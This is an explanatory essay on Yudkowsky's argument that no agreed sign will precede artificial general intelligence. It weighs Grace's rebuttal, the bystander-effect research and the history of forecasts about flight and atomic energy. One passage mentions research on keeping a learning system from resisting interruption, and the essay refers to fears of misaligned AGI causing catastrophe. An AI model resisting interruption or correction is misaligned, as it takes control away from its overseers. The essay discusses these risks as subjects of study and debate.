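# Urgency without dates: the argument that no fire alarm will announce artificial general intelligence

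## What does the 2017 essay argue?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. People disagree about the definition, and so about what would count as its arrival. AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend. Some researchers fear that a misaligned AGI could cause a catastrophe, possibly even human extinction. How long they think they have to prevent one depends on their timelines, which are their estimates of when AGI will arrive, ideally given as a probability for each year.

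In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, predicted that no agreed sign would show that AGI was near. He concluded that nobody should put off work on alignment until timelines become clear. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the risks of AI. MIRI (2017) published the essay on its blog on 13 October.

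The argument relies on two ideas about groups. One is common knowledge, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) explains with the example of a class whose instructor is going to be late. Each student may know this and still think that nobody else does. If one of them says it aloud, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The announcement changes what the students can expect of one another, even though each of them already knew the instructor would be late.

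The other idea is pluralistic ignorance, in which members of a group misjudge what their peers privately think. According to Miller's *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), the social psychologist Floyd Allport introduced the idea a century ago. For example, when confused students in a lecture ask no questions, each takes the others' silence to mean that everyone else understands. Similarly, people who privately worry about a danger can take each other's outward calm as evidence of safety.

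In a 1968 experiment, groups of people often sat still while smoke filled the room, which Yudkowsky attributes to pluralistic ignorance. Visible smoke is a better sign of a fire than a ringing alarm is, and he could not recall one alarm in his life that had come with a real fire. Yet people get up for the alarm and sit through the smoke, so he concludes that they did not lack evidence. The alarm makes it common knowledge that leaving is acceptable, so nobody loses face by standing up. On this account, people who hesitate mistake their worry about what others will think for doubt about the fire.

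In the essay, a fire alarm for AGI would be a sign that makes it common knowledge that AGI is near and that reacting is socially acceptable. The essay uses "smoke" to mean any lesser warning sign, which people can still dispute.

### The case for waiting

Yudkowsky was replying to people who thought that alignment work should wait until AGI was closer. He names none of them, but examples are easy to find. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese web company Baidu, told a San Francisco conference that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Fortune (2016) reported that Ng did not object to other people forming committees on the subject but did not want to sit on one. A forum post, *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("unfriendly AI"), gives his reasoning more fully. Ng said that evil AI might come in hundreds or thousands of years, and "I don't know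 how to productively work on that". Six weeks before the essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) saw "hysteria" in the talk of how powerful AI would become and how quickly.

The Obama administration held a milder view. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces the main passages of an official report that put general AI at least decades away and concluded that long-term worries about it "should have little impact on current policy". The report still recommended some research on longer-term capabilities, and said the right near-term policies were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. Obama told *Wired* that there was some prudence in thinking about benchmarks that would show general intelligence was on the horizon. He said that if it was three or five decades off, later generations would "see it coming and figure it out".

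Yudkowsky argues against that hope. Anyone who proposes to start later needs a way to know when to start, and he thinks most of them are relying, without saying so, on a future event that nobody has specified. He gives five reasons against the plan.

### Five grounds

Yudkowsky first argues that artificial general intelligence being far away would not justify putting off thinking about it. If astronomers spotted an alien ship due to land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. He credits the comparison to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. It had appeared in 2014 in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, an article by Hawking, Russell and others, in which humanity answers the aliens with "call us when you get here". Yudkowsky says that anyone who honestly planned to start later would have a schedule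 listing the tasks, how many years before the landing each should begin, and why it should not begin sooner. He considers waiting without such a schedule to be procrastination. He also argues that people who had searched hard and found nothing useful to do should be alarmed, but the people he has in mind seem quite relaxed.

The analogy assumes that the ship is visibly on its way and that everybody knows the date, which Ng would not grant. It also doesn't address Ng's actual complaint, which was that there was nothing productive to do. On that point, Yudkowsky mostly cites three research agendas that already existed, though he could have cited more. According to MIRI, Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford sent the White House four topics in 2016 that it called "shovel ready". They included how to keep a learning system from resisting interruption and how to supervise one when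 feedback becomes sparse. By then it was hard to claim that there was no work to propose, though people could still doubt its value.

Yudkowsky turns next to history. Inventions tend to look decades away until just before they arrive, even to their inventors. His examples are Wilbur Wright two years before powered flight and Enrico Fermi three years before the first nuclear reactor. He argues that "I don't see how to do it" feels the same whether an invention is a few years away or decades away. If experts are about equally likely to say "decades" in both cases, then hearing them say it should barely change anyone's estimate. Hindsight hides this, because a reader of history already knows which signs mattered. He is not saying that a forecast of fifty years really means two, since people also said that flight was decades off when it was.

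The third argument is that most forecasters don't know enough to judge when a technology will arrive. It arrives when the best-informed team can build it, but most forecasters, including experts, go by how hard it seems to them, which reflects average knowledge. Three months before Fermi built a reactor, he no longer thought one was far off, because he had seen how to do it. Physicists outside the project could have gone on saying it was fifty years away while the reactor was running. To know that AGI is decades away, a person would have to know which pieces are missing and how hard each is to get, and Yudkowsky doubts that anyone will know this until all the pieces are in place. He accepts that the same ignorance counts against confident claims that AGI is close. He suspects that the best forecasters of the past were those who said all along that it could be tomorrow or could be decades.

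Researchers who thought AGI was distant often stressed how laborious their work was, and how little the public appreciated this. Yudkowsky answers that better tools quickly reduce the labour. He asked on Twitter how many years it takes before one graduate student can do in a week the most that the entire field could once do with neural networks. The most common answer was five. This matched his own impression, but he did not know the respondents' credentials, so the figure is a rule of thumb at best. His argument that frontier work will always feel hard does not depend on it. Employers pay researchers to do what is hard at the time, so the work will feel just as hard in the year before AGI. He sees the same sentiment in the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 called the idea of getting energy from atoms "moonshine", when splitting them was slow work by hand. Better tools do not show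 that unsolved problems will be solved, but they undercut the argument that AGI is distant because research is laborious today.

Finally, Yudkowsky doubts that people who confidently say AGI is far off are relying on any model of progress. He reasons that anyone who knows what AI will be unable to do in ten years should easily be able to name things it will be unable to do in two. When he asked a panel of eminent researchers to name such things, they were silent at first and then gave two tentative answers.

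Yudkowsky also cites a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, who asked 352 researchers from two machine-learning conferences for their forecasts. One group's combined forecast gave even odds that machines would do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people within 121 years. Another group, asked the same question about every *task*, gave even odds within 44 years. Yudkowsky thinks this happens when people have to produce a number they do not have and sense which answer sounds respectable. The survey's design may also explain part of the gap, because the first group had already estimated dates for several individual occupations before answering about all of them, possibly pushing their final answer later. Even so, a 77-year difference between two such similar questions leaves little reason to rely on either number.

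### Why people can argue about every sign

Yudkowsky still expects evidence, but he denies that any of it will settle the matter. He uses two games to explain why.

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Some people had thought that no machine could do this without real progress towards general intelligence. But such a milestone can mean either that AI has advanced further than people believed or that the task was easier than they believed. Yudkowsky attributes Deep Blue's win mostly to chess being easier, because the techniques that won the match did not carry over to much else. He expects such disappointments, because nobody knows in advance how much thinking a task requires or how easily a program can avoid that thinking by using a simpler method. The first impressive tasks that AI masters will therefore tend to be the ones whose difficulty people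 had most overestimated.

In 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go by applying fairly general learning methods to a special case. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that existing methods would go further towards generality than he had expected, and he also lowered his opinion of whatever the human cortex does when it learns. But another observer could conclude from the same match that Go had turned out to be easy, just as chess had. He says that deciding between these readings would require watching a thousand Earths and counting how often AGI follows within ten years of a computer's victory at Go, and there is only one Earth to observe.

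That standard is demanding, since people reach working agreement on plenty of one-off questions without such statistics. The comparison of the two programs shows that somebody can always dispute a warning sign, but not whether enough people will dispute a strong one, which depends on how people behave rather than on facts about chess or Go.

Yudkowsky's second argument starts from the three reasons sceptics gave in popular articles for thinking AGI distant: they did not know how to build it, their work was painfully hard, and the systems they dealt with every day were still stupid. By the same reasoning, they would believe AGI was near only once they could see how to build it with their current tools, their jobs stopped feeling difficult, or they met a system that seemed clever in conversation in ways that still felt magical. He says AGI would already exist by then. For the difficulty of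 the job, this follows from his point about tools. He also treated clever conversation as inseparable from AGI, but that claim has held up less well, since chatbots now converse well and people still disagree about whether any of them is an AGI.

He therefore predicts that there will be no fire alarm "that is not an actual running AGI". He does allow for weaker signs. A flood of startling papers might make it respectable to say that AGI is fifteen or even ten years away, while heads of major laboratories keep writing articles against the people who worry about it. He also takes seriously the possibility that there will be little visible sign outside some secret project, as with the atomic bomb before Hiroshima. If a general panic breaks out, he expects the cause to be something like a Hollywood film.

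He also observes that nobody had proposed a fire alarm for AGI together with a convincing argument for how much time it would leave and a list of the projects that should begin only then. He predicts that if someone did, the next person to try would say something completely different. The White House exercise partly supports him. Researchers gave three kinds of answer when officials asked which milestones would show that general AI was approaching, according to MIRI's excerpts. Some looked for success at broader and less structured tasks, such as a robot that cleans a house as well as a person does. Others looked for one method that could do the work of several, and others for the solution to a particular technical problem, usually how to transfer what a system has learned from one task to another. None of these answers included a number of years.

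### Saying "later"

Yudkowsky thinks that even if a clear sign came, the people who had been waiting for it would mishandle it, by what he calls the law of continued failure. He imagines a country incompetent enough to protect every bank account with a nine-digit number stored in plain text. When a hundred million of these numbers leak, the country will not become good at security, because a country capable of responding well would never have set up such a system. Likewise, authorities who are unconcerned about aliens arriving in thirty years will not start to reason carefully when they hear it might be five. He makes an exception for institutions that already do nearly everything right and fail at only a step or two.

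This maxim is supported by an illustration, but at least one case fits it badly. Katja Grace, of the survey, mentions the case in a long reply to the essay (Grace 2021). In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported that the evidence strongly supported the theory of ozone depletion, and the report seems to have prodded governments that had done little until then into a round of national bans on the gases responsible.

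Yudkowsky compares delay in AI research to delay he saw in fundraising. In MIRI's early days, he recalls, people who had given money the year before were likely to give again, while people who had planned to give "next year" were quite often still planning to give "next year" when that year came. He offers no figures, and he grants that some students waited for good reasons and did later donate. But he expects the same pattern in research, where people who want to wait until they understand AI better will want to wait again next year, since there will always be more to understand.

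Yudkowsky proposes a test to separate real doubt from embarrassment. Someone who thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within N years, but feels that this is too uncertain to act on, imagines that everyone else on Earth gives the same odds and agrees that some policy P is the right response. The probability has not changed, so if doing P would feel very different in that case, doubt about the timing was not what held them back.

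The test works better for some policies than for others. Many policies work only when other people join in, so universal agreement would remove a real obstacle as well as the imagined one. A general slowdown could achieve a lot, for example, but a company that slows down alone may achieve little. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a person in a coordination problem has reason to play their part only if they expect the others to play theirs. Alignment research is a fairer case for Yudkowsky, because one person can do some of it whether or not anybody approves. He adds that if everyone did come to agree, P would no longer be neglected, and anyone who had waited for that agreement would be late. MIRI's newsletter announced the essay with the choice he draws from this: "You can either act despite that, or not act."

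### Four claims

Several claims run together in the essay, and a reader can accept some of them without the rest. It helps to pull four apart:

- The social claim: fear of looking foolish suppresses action on dangers that people privately suspect.
- The epistemic claim: the timing of AGI will stay murky until very near the end.
- The forecast: no agreed sign will come before AGI itself.
- The practical claim: people should act now.

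The social and epistemic claims are independent. People could be too embarrassed to mention a danger even if they knew its exact date, and a group without that embarrassment could still not know the date. The forecast that no alarm will come does depend on the epistemic claim. If some milestone showed to within a few years when AGI would arrive, somebody could announce it, and public announcement is how common knowledge usually comes about. The social claim mainly makes the forecast important, because people who act readily on their own judgement would have little need for an alarm.

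Grace is agnostic about whether an alarm will come, and she tentatively accepts that shame about seeming afraid makes people less cautious. But she disagrees with Yudkowsky that it paralyses them, and thinks it only slows them down. When there might be a fire, one person remarks on a smell, another gets up to look, and concern grows gradually without an alarm. Similarly, she thinks the evidence about AI will keep changing until AGI arrives, and people can choose when to act. In her view, Yudkowsky's choice between acting now and doing nothing until the end leaves out most of their options. She therefore advises anyone whose best guess was to do nothing about AGI not to act merely because they learn that no alarm is coming. She suggests they try to assess the evidence themselves and correct for the tendency towards nonchalance.

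She seems right on that last point. Although the forecast removes a reason to wait, the practical claim needs premises beyond the four to justify acting: that AGI could be dangerous, that useful work exists today, and that the work is worth the effort. Yudkowsky argues for little of this in the essay and refers readers elsewhere.

The practical claim depends only partly on the forecast. Waiting is safe only if an agreed sign of AGI comes and leaves enough time to prepare. The forecast denies that any agreed sign will come. The story of the alien ship shows that waiting can fail even with a sign, since thirty years' notice is not enough for a job that takes forty. Someone could therefore reject the forecast, along with the social and epistemic claims, and still conclude that work should begin now because preparation will take a long time.

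Yudkowsky does not say that AGI is near, and his argument does not require it to be. He says that it is hard to guess how many insights are still missing, and that it will probably be about as hard after the next breakthrough. Andrew Ng wrote in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat* that everyone in the field hoped for a breakthrough but "none of us can predict when there will be one". The two drew opposite conclusions from similar uncertainty. Ng saw no realistic path from AI to a threat against humanity and thought that policymakers were already misallocating resources to "a phantom", while Yudkowsky saw a danger and work to be done on it.

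Yudkowsky wants people to do alignment research. He does not call in the essay for new laws or a halt to AI development, and he never specifies policy P. He asks people who intend to work on alignment "later" to spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best scheme they can for aligning an AGI, and to do some useful work on that scheme. They may assume, if they must, that the AGI will be built with something like present technology. He also asks them to publish the scheme, if only on Facebook, so that the fear of looking foolish gives them a reason to think harder.

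## Do people ignore danger until an alarm makes it respectable to react?

The essay claims that fear of looking foolish stops people from acting on dangers they privately suspect. This claim relies mainly on one experiment, which the American psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968 as *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. Students filled in a questionnaire in a waiting room while smoke came in through a wall vent. The experimenters watched whether anyone reported the smoke, and ended the session after six minutes if nobody had.

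Of the 24 students who sat alone, 18 (75%) reported the smoke, and half of the 24 had done so within two minutes of noticing it. Another ten students each sat with two actors, who glanced at the smoke, shrugged and went on writing. Only one of the ten reported it. Another 24 students sat in eight groups of three with no actors, and somebody reported the smoke in three of those groups.

The groups of three provide the strongest evidence, because any one of the three members could report the smoke. If being with others made no difference, each member would have the same 25% chance of not reporting it as a lone student. All three would then fail to report it less than 2% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25), so more than 98% of groups would include someone who did. In fact, only 38% did. Only one of these 24 students reported the smoke in the first four minutes, by which time all the lone students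 who ever reported it had done so. The samples were small, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

People in groups also took longer to notice the smoke. According to Grace, lone students typically noticed it within five seconds, while the first person in a group took about twenty. Latané and Darley thought this was because people look around the room when they are alone, but keep their eyes on their work among strangers to avoid staring.

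### What kept them in their seats

The students who stayed told the experimenters that they had decided the smoke was not from a fire. Many took it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Some thought it was smog, put there to simulate a city, and two suggested a "truth gas" that would make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Nearly all said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room.

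Latané and Darley concluded that other people's calm changed how the students interpreted the smoke. Yudkowsky puts more weight on embarrassment. He says each student tries to look calm while checking the others, who are doing the same. The two accounts are compatible, because students who hide their worry can mislead others into thinking there is no danger. But in Latané and Darley's account, a student who stays seated sincerely believes there is no fire, while in Yudkowsky's the student suspects there is one and is afraid to show it.

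Taken at face value, the students' interview answers favour Latané and Darley. But the same students denied that the others in the room had influenced them, when the comparison with lone students makes that influence obvious, so their accounts of their own motives are unreliable. Yudkowsky's theory also predicts such answers, because he thinks people mistake their embarrassment for doubt. A better test, which the smoke experiment did not include, would give each student a hidden button for reporting the smoke. If embarrassment were the obstacle, people in groups would press it about as often as people alone, but if they really believed the smoke was steam, the button would change little.

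An earlier experiment by the same two psychologists came closer. Participants heard what seemed to be someone having a severe seizure in another room. Those who thought nobody else could hear it were much more likely to help than those who thought four others could, and on average they reacted in less than a third of the time. Participants could not see whether the other listeners were calm or be seen by them, so neither explanation of the smoke experiment works well here. The usual explanation for the seizure result is diffusion of responsibility. FORRT's *Bystander Effect*, a chapter in an open textbook, describes this as people in groups taking less responsibility because they assume that others will step in.

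Researchers who study fires have not settled the matter either. *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited* (2015), a review of the field, suggests that when others stay passive, a person may perceive less risk or may ignore their own judgement of it. The review calls for more studies to distinguish between these explanations.

If people who seem relaxed about AGI are hiding their fear, permission to show it might be enough to make them act. But if they sincerely think there is nothing to fear, partly because their colleagues seem untroubled, permission will do little. They would need better evidence or visibly worried colleagues.

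### Later experiments and real emergencies

Yudkowsky wrote that he had read a number of replications and variations and that "the effect size is blatant", but added that psychology's replication crisis had cast some doubt on everything. In 1981, Latané and a colleague, Steve Nida, reviewed more than 50 studies and concluded, in words quoted by *Bystander Effect* (2019), that the effect had "withstood the tests of time and replication".

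The bystander effect has held up, but it is smaller than the smoke-filled room experiment suggests. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 results from over 7,700 participants, covering research from the 1960s to 2010. The average effect was g = −0.35, so the presence of others lowered helping by about a third of a standard deviation. If half of people would help when alone, and willingness to help follows a bell curve, an effect of that size would lower the share to about 36%. In the smoke experiment, the share who reported the smoke fell from 75% of people alone to 10% of those sitting with two actors. That drop was extreme partly because of the actors. Fischer and colleagues found a weaker effect when the other bystanders were ordinary participants than when they were confederates told to do nothing. The effect was also weaker when the bystanders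 were not strangers.

The effect also shrank when people perceived the situation as dangerous. Fischer had already shown this in an experiment where participants saw a man turn violent towards a woman. According to *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, 50% of lone participants went to help when the man was small and skinny, compared with 6% of those with company. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%. The explanation in the meta-analysis is that people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly, are more aroused by it, and so help more.

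That explanation supports Yudkowsky's argument more than it first appears to. Other people's presence inhibits a response most when it is unclear whether anything is wrong, and the danger from AGI is very unclear. The effect can also persist when the threat is grave. A 2024 study, *Bystanders' willingness to assist using automated external defibrillators during cardiac arrest*, found that people were less willing to call for help or fetch a defibrillator when others were present, or when they thought somebody more competent was there. The study only covered what people said they would do, but people who leave the dangers of AI to experts could plausibly be deferring in the same way.

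Camera footage from public places is more encouraging. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied aggressive incidents in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, and found that at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten. Discover Society's *The Helpful Bystander* (2019) puts the typical number who intervene at three or four. Each person may still be less likely to help in a crowd. If each of ten bystanders has only a 20% chance of stepping in, the chance that at least one does is 89%.

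Larger numbers did not help the students in the smoke, since three of them together did worse than one alone. The footage also concerns a different problem. People watching a street fight can see that it is a fight and only have to decide whether to act, but the students first had to work out whether the smoke was dangerous, as people do with AI. Findings also conflict on whether the level of danger matters. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?* (2025), a review, cites camera research in which it made no difference to how likely bystanders were to intervene. How bystanders coordinate once they start to act matters most for a long public debate, but it has had "surprisingly little research", according to *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd*.

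### Do fire alarms work like that?

Yudkowsky's argument that embarrassment keeps people from reacting to danger also relies on his claim that people sit through smoke but leave when an alarm sounds. Grace doubts that people respond to alarms as reliably as this argument requires, and that when they do respond, it is because the alarm makes leaving socially acceptable.

Grace starts with a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment with an added alarm. The lone participant jumps up to investigate, while participants surrounded by actors stay in the room. Dominic Abrams, the professor in the film, told her it was a genuine experiment but his team never wrote it up. In a second film, people who hear a fire alarm grow more nervous as they wait for instructions, then promptly obey a person in a vest. She also cites the 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester, which killed ten people, all in the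 restaurant. An evacuation expert said that diners who had paid for their meals could see the smoke and hear the alarms but still felt they had time to finish eating. Grace is not sure how well supported that account is. Her remaining evidence is a month of tweets by people ignoring alarms in places such as an airport and a hospital. These can't show how common this is, because people who leave quietly have less to tweet about.

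A controlled experiment supports her more firmly. Kinateder and Warren (2016), in *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, tested 150 people one at a time to see whether they would leave when a fire alarm went off. Compared with a control group, people were less likely to leave if a bystander stayed put and more likely to leave if the bystander left. The same happened in a virtual room, though the passive bystander had less influence there. So people still take cues from one another when an alarm sounds, much as they do when they see smoke.

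As for the people who do leave, Grace asks what exactly the alarm has made common knowledge. It can hardly be that there is a fire, since alarms so rarely mean one. Nor can it be some particular small risk of fire, because nobody knows what the risk is. Perhaps it is simply that leaving is no longer embarrassing, but then something has to explain how that came about. Besides, anyone who has seen people ignore an alarm cannot be sure that everyone present regards leaving as acceptable, and common knowledge requires that kind of certainty all the way up. This last objection is too strict, because people can coordinate perfectly well on what others will very probably think. The question of where the alarm gets its power is a good one, though, and Grace has several answers:

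- Authority: people mostly leave dormitories, schools and other large institutions, where staying means a quarrel with the university police or the fire brigade.
- Noise: the sound is so unpleasant that even someone with no fear of fire has a reason to go outside.
- Impersonal evidence: a person who gets up to look for a fire can point to the alarm, and need not defend their own nose.
- Waking people: alarms reach those who have no other evidence of a fire, because they are asleep or elsewhere in the building.

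She guesses that the last of these matters a great deal, although she recalls seeing data in which most people who died in fires were awake. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of the essay added that schools drill children to respond to alarms, probably because some children once did not.

Any of these would explain why people leave for an alarm and stay for smoke, without supposing that the people in the smoke were secretly afraid. So Yudkowsky's contrast does not show that people ignore smoke because they are embarrassed to react. Embarrassment may still play a part, and Grace thinks it does, but impersonal evidence can reduce it by degrees. Someone nervous about mentioning AI risk in 2021 could say "have you seen GPT-3 though?", referring to OpenAI's 2020 language model, or cite the survey that Grace helped run, in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of an outcome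 as bad as human extinction. Each of these makes the conversation a little easier without having to convince everyone at once. People also set up authority and drills in advance, and they could do so for AI.

### Is it really fear?

"Fear shame" is Grace's name for the hypothesis that people everywhere are less cautious in public because they expect others to judge them for being afraid. She finds several reasons to doubt it.

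The groups may have been right. The smoke was harmless, so the students who stayed seated didn't misjudge the danger, and people on their own may be too jumpy. Two calm companions are also some evidence that all is well. But that defence is weak for the groups of three, because nobody in them had investigated the smoke, and each student was relying on the calm of others who knew no more about it.

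Grace also doubts that shame about fear explains the paralysis, because the same thing happens when fear isn't involved. She finds it hard to wear a cape in public, correct a professor's equation in front of a class, or dance when nobody else is dancing. She expects she would also find it hard to leave a room full of people doing a questionnaire, even if hundred-dollar bills were falling past the window. She suggests that people may dislike standing out in general, or that leaving a group is a bid for the others to follow, which is humiliating if nobody does. To test the second idea against fear shame, someone could say "I'm just going outside because I'm an unreasonably cautious person" as they leave. The remark admits fear but doesn't invite anyone to follow. It should make leaving harder if shame about fear holds people back, and easier if they dread making a failed bid. Grace's intuition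 is that it would make leaving easier, but she has not run the experiment.

She still thinks the pressure against showing fear is somewhat stronger overall than the pressure to show it. But plenty of people feel pressure to show fear, as a fair number told her in a Twitter poll, and people often voice fears loudly in public on little evidence. Yudkowsky's argument depends on a bias against caution in particular. A general reluctance to stand out would discourage the first people who worried about AGI from showing it, but once worry became normal in some circle, the same reluctance would discourage people there from showing that they weren't worried.

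### Concern without an alarm

In Grace's model, concern spreads gradually as people compare impressions, and it can fade the same way. She gives two examples from around the time the essay came out. At three one morning, her boyfriend asked whether she could smell smoke. She had already checked the house and found people on Twitter who could smell it too, so he went back to bed. Another time, she and some colleagues heard a very loud bang in a foreign city. The others joked about it and changed the subject, while she kept worrying and discreetly looked it up on her phone. She grants that embarrassment played a part in the second case, but thinks the jokes were also a way of testing the others' concern, and that a serious reply could have turned the conversation serious.

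The first person to leave a smoky building stakes their reputation on there being a fire, which makes leaving less embarrassing for the next person. Eventually the people outside form a group that approve of one another and look down on those still indoors, so joining them becomes a kind of conformity. Grace thinks something like this happened with climate change and covid, where how afraid people were came to signal which political side they were on.

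She uses her historical cases to argue that societies often act on a danger without any single moment that settles the matter. She compares the ozone case to one person who smells smoke, goes looking, finds a fire and comes back to tell their friends, since smaller groups were presumably already worried and investigating before the National Academy of Sciences reported in 1976. With recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, a few scientists began to worry about certain experiments. Their concern spread and led to the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists discussed how to do such work safely, though other scientists opposed the worried group to the end. Hiroshima is the closest thing to a true alarm on her list, but Japan had not surrendered when the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later, and it is unclear what "evacuating" would have meant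 for everyone else.

Grace says that her accounts of these cases are sketchy, and the one about ozone comes from a quick look at Wikipedia. The cases refute the strong view that people never act on a danger until an alarm sounds, but they are much weaker evidence that people act in time. She picked cases in which many people were cautious, and a list of disasters that nobody prevented would look different. Even on her own list, few people would call the response to climate change or covid prompt. The biologists at Asilomar also had an advantage, because many of the worried ones ran the experiments themselves and could hold off. The Academy's report was an authoritative public statement that made it easier for governments to act, which is much of what Yudkowsky means by an alarm. He and Grace disagree less about ozone than about whether such events have to be all or nothing.

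Grace does not think people should act merely because no alarm is coming. If most people once thought the world was flat, and no event was ever going to make it respectable to disagree, people would still have needed evidence to believe it was round. To correct for nonchalance, she suggests that people ask themselves whether they would be embarrassed to express deep concern about AI among their present friends and colleagues. They can also make it easier for others to speak, for instance by discussing AI in small groups and responding to other people's odd worries with curiosity.

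### Six minutes and several decades

If Grace is right, the essay is wrong that people sit still until something gives them permission to act. Of the essay's four claims, this directly undermines only the social one, and a weaker version survives, that people respond more slowly to an ambiguous danger when others are present. Her criticism does not address the claim that the timing of AGI will stay unclear, and she takes no position on whether an agreed sign will come. Preparation takes time, which still gives the practical claim whatever support it did before, but that claim can no longer rest on a choice between acting now and waiting forever.

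Latané and Darley stopped their 1968 experiment after six minutes, when five of the eight groups still had not reported the smoke. We therefore don't know whether those groups would have reported it later or not at all, and Yudkowsky and Grace disagree about roughly the same question.

A debate that lasts decades also gives people many chances to do what the students did not. They can talk privately, read, gather evidence, find allies and watch what happens to those who speak up first. By 2017 several people, including Stephen Hawking, had spoken up about AGI. The people whose opinions matter most are often specialists, and *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited* cites a study in which experts relied less than untrained people on information from others. On the other hand, the students had nothing to gain by staying in the smoke, whereas many people who work on AI have careers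 and money at stake, and the smoke experiments don't measure the effect of that. The experiments make it plausible that calm colleagues could be misleading one another about AI, but they are very weak evidence of how long this would continue. The way concern has spread since 2017, up to the public reaction of autumn 2026, is a better guide.

Grace concedes in a footnote that a slow response can still be fatal if the danger arrives first. She is more worried about AI than most people, and she suspects that by the time society agrees to act it will be too late. She would prefer to move earlier because of what she already believes about AI, not because of anything she has learned about fire alarms.

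## How much warning have new technologies given?

Yudkowsky's claim that the timing of AGI will stay unclear until very near the end relies more on history than on psychology. His main evidence is three remarks, by Wilbur Wright in 1901, Ernest Rutherford in 1933 and Enrico Fermi in 1939, each doubting something that happened within ten years. But two of the three survive only as later recollections, and in each case other well-informed people expected the invention soon.

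### Flight

According to the collection Great Aviation Quotes, Wilbur Wright told the Aéro Club de France in November 1908 that he had said to his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. He added that being so wrong had shocked him and that he had avoided all predictions since. In a passage reproduced in Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years*, he instead remembered predicting that men would fly one day, but not "within our lifetime". Orville later recalled the figure as a thousand years. Wilbur's pessimism was probably real, but the figure of fifty years is not very reliable.

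The brothers had just had a bad summer. Their 1901 glider produced too little lift, and they suspected an error in the formula or measurements they had relied on. They had broken the distance record for gliding, and Octave Chanute, an engineer who visited their camp, assured them that nobody had ever achieved better results. Wilbur still considered the season a failure, given the time and money they had spent. The remark reflects his discouragement that summer, but he was soon back at work, and on 18 September he presented *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901) to a society of engineers in Chicago.

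Others had been more hopeful for years. In May 1896 Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, launched an unmanned steam-powered model from a houseboat on the Potomac. It flew for about a minute and a half and covered up to 3,000 feet. Alexander Graham Bell watched the flight and thought it would convince anyone who saw it that mechanical flight was practical. Langley wrote in *The Strand Magazine* the next year that the "great universal highway overhead is now soon to be opened", a passage that *Mechanical Flight* reproduces. The journal *Flying* put his picture first when it began publication in January 1901. The University of Houston describes him as the person everyone expected to win the race to fly.

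Langley correctly expected flight to come soon, but he was wrong about how it would come. After his full-sized machine failed in October 1903, a *New York Times* editorial suggested that a working one might take a million years or more to evolve. IFLScience's *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn't Fly For A Million Years* points out that the Wrights flew 69 days later. By then the public had had seven years of warning from Langley's models. But a newspaper reader could not tell whether to believe Langley or those who mocked him, and Wilbur Wright himself had briefly been a pessimist.

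Some of the same people also made the opposite mistake. In January 1908 Wright recalled, in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, that French rivals had promised two years earlier to surpass the brothers within three months. He held to his own prediction that an independent solution would take at least five years, though that November he said he had given up predicting. Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel in July 1909, but he had watched Wilbur fly in France by then, so his flight doesn't show whether five years was too long.

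### The chain reaction

Rutherford's remark is better documented. He gave his speech to the British Association on 11 September 1933, and newspapers as far away as New Zealand reported it within two days, for example in the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933). The physics blog post *Advent calendar #23* (Backreaction, 2011) quotes the version in *The Times*. Rutherford was discussing experiments that split atoms by firing protons at them. He said these could not be expected to yield energy on average, and that anyone who looked to them for power "was talking moonshine".

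Rutherford was right about the method he was describing. He also limited the claim to the means and knowledge of the time, according to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*. He objected that the process used more energy than it released, though Yudkowsky reads the remark as a complaint about laborious work. Better equipment for firing protons would not have fixed the energy loss. The solution was a different process, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus and the fragments release more neutrons. The episode still supports Yudkowsky's point that people judge the future by the tools they have.

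Rutherford may have deliberately played down atomic energy. Backreaction cites the historian John Jenkin, who argues that he did so to postpone a dreadful weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* describes his fear that people would release the energy before they had learned to live in peace. But Isidor Rabi, Niels Bohr, Robert Millikan and Albert Einstein were also sceptical of atomic energy, so a secret motive is hardly needed to explain Rutherford's doubts.

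At least one reader drew the opposite conclusion. In *Reminiscences* (1968), a memoir transcribed from taped interviews, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard recalled reading about the speech in London and puzzling over it as he walked. As he crossed Southampton Row, it occurred to him that an element absorbing one neutron and emitting two could sustain a chain reaction. He filed for a patent in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. When he told other physicists about the idea, he "couldn't evoke any enthusiasm".

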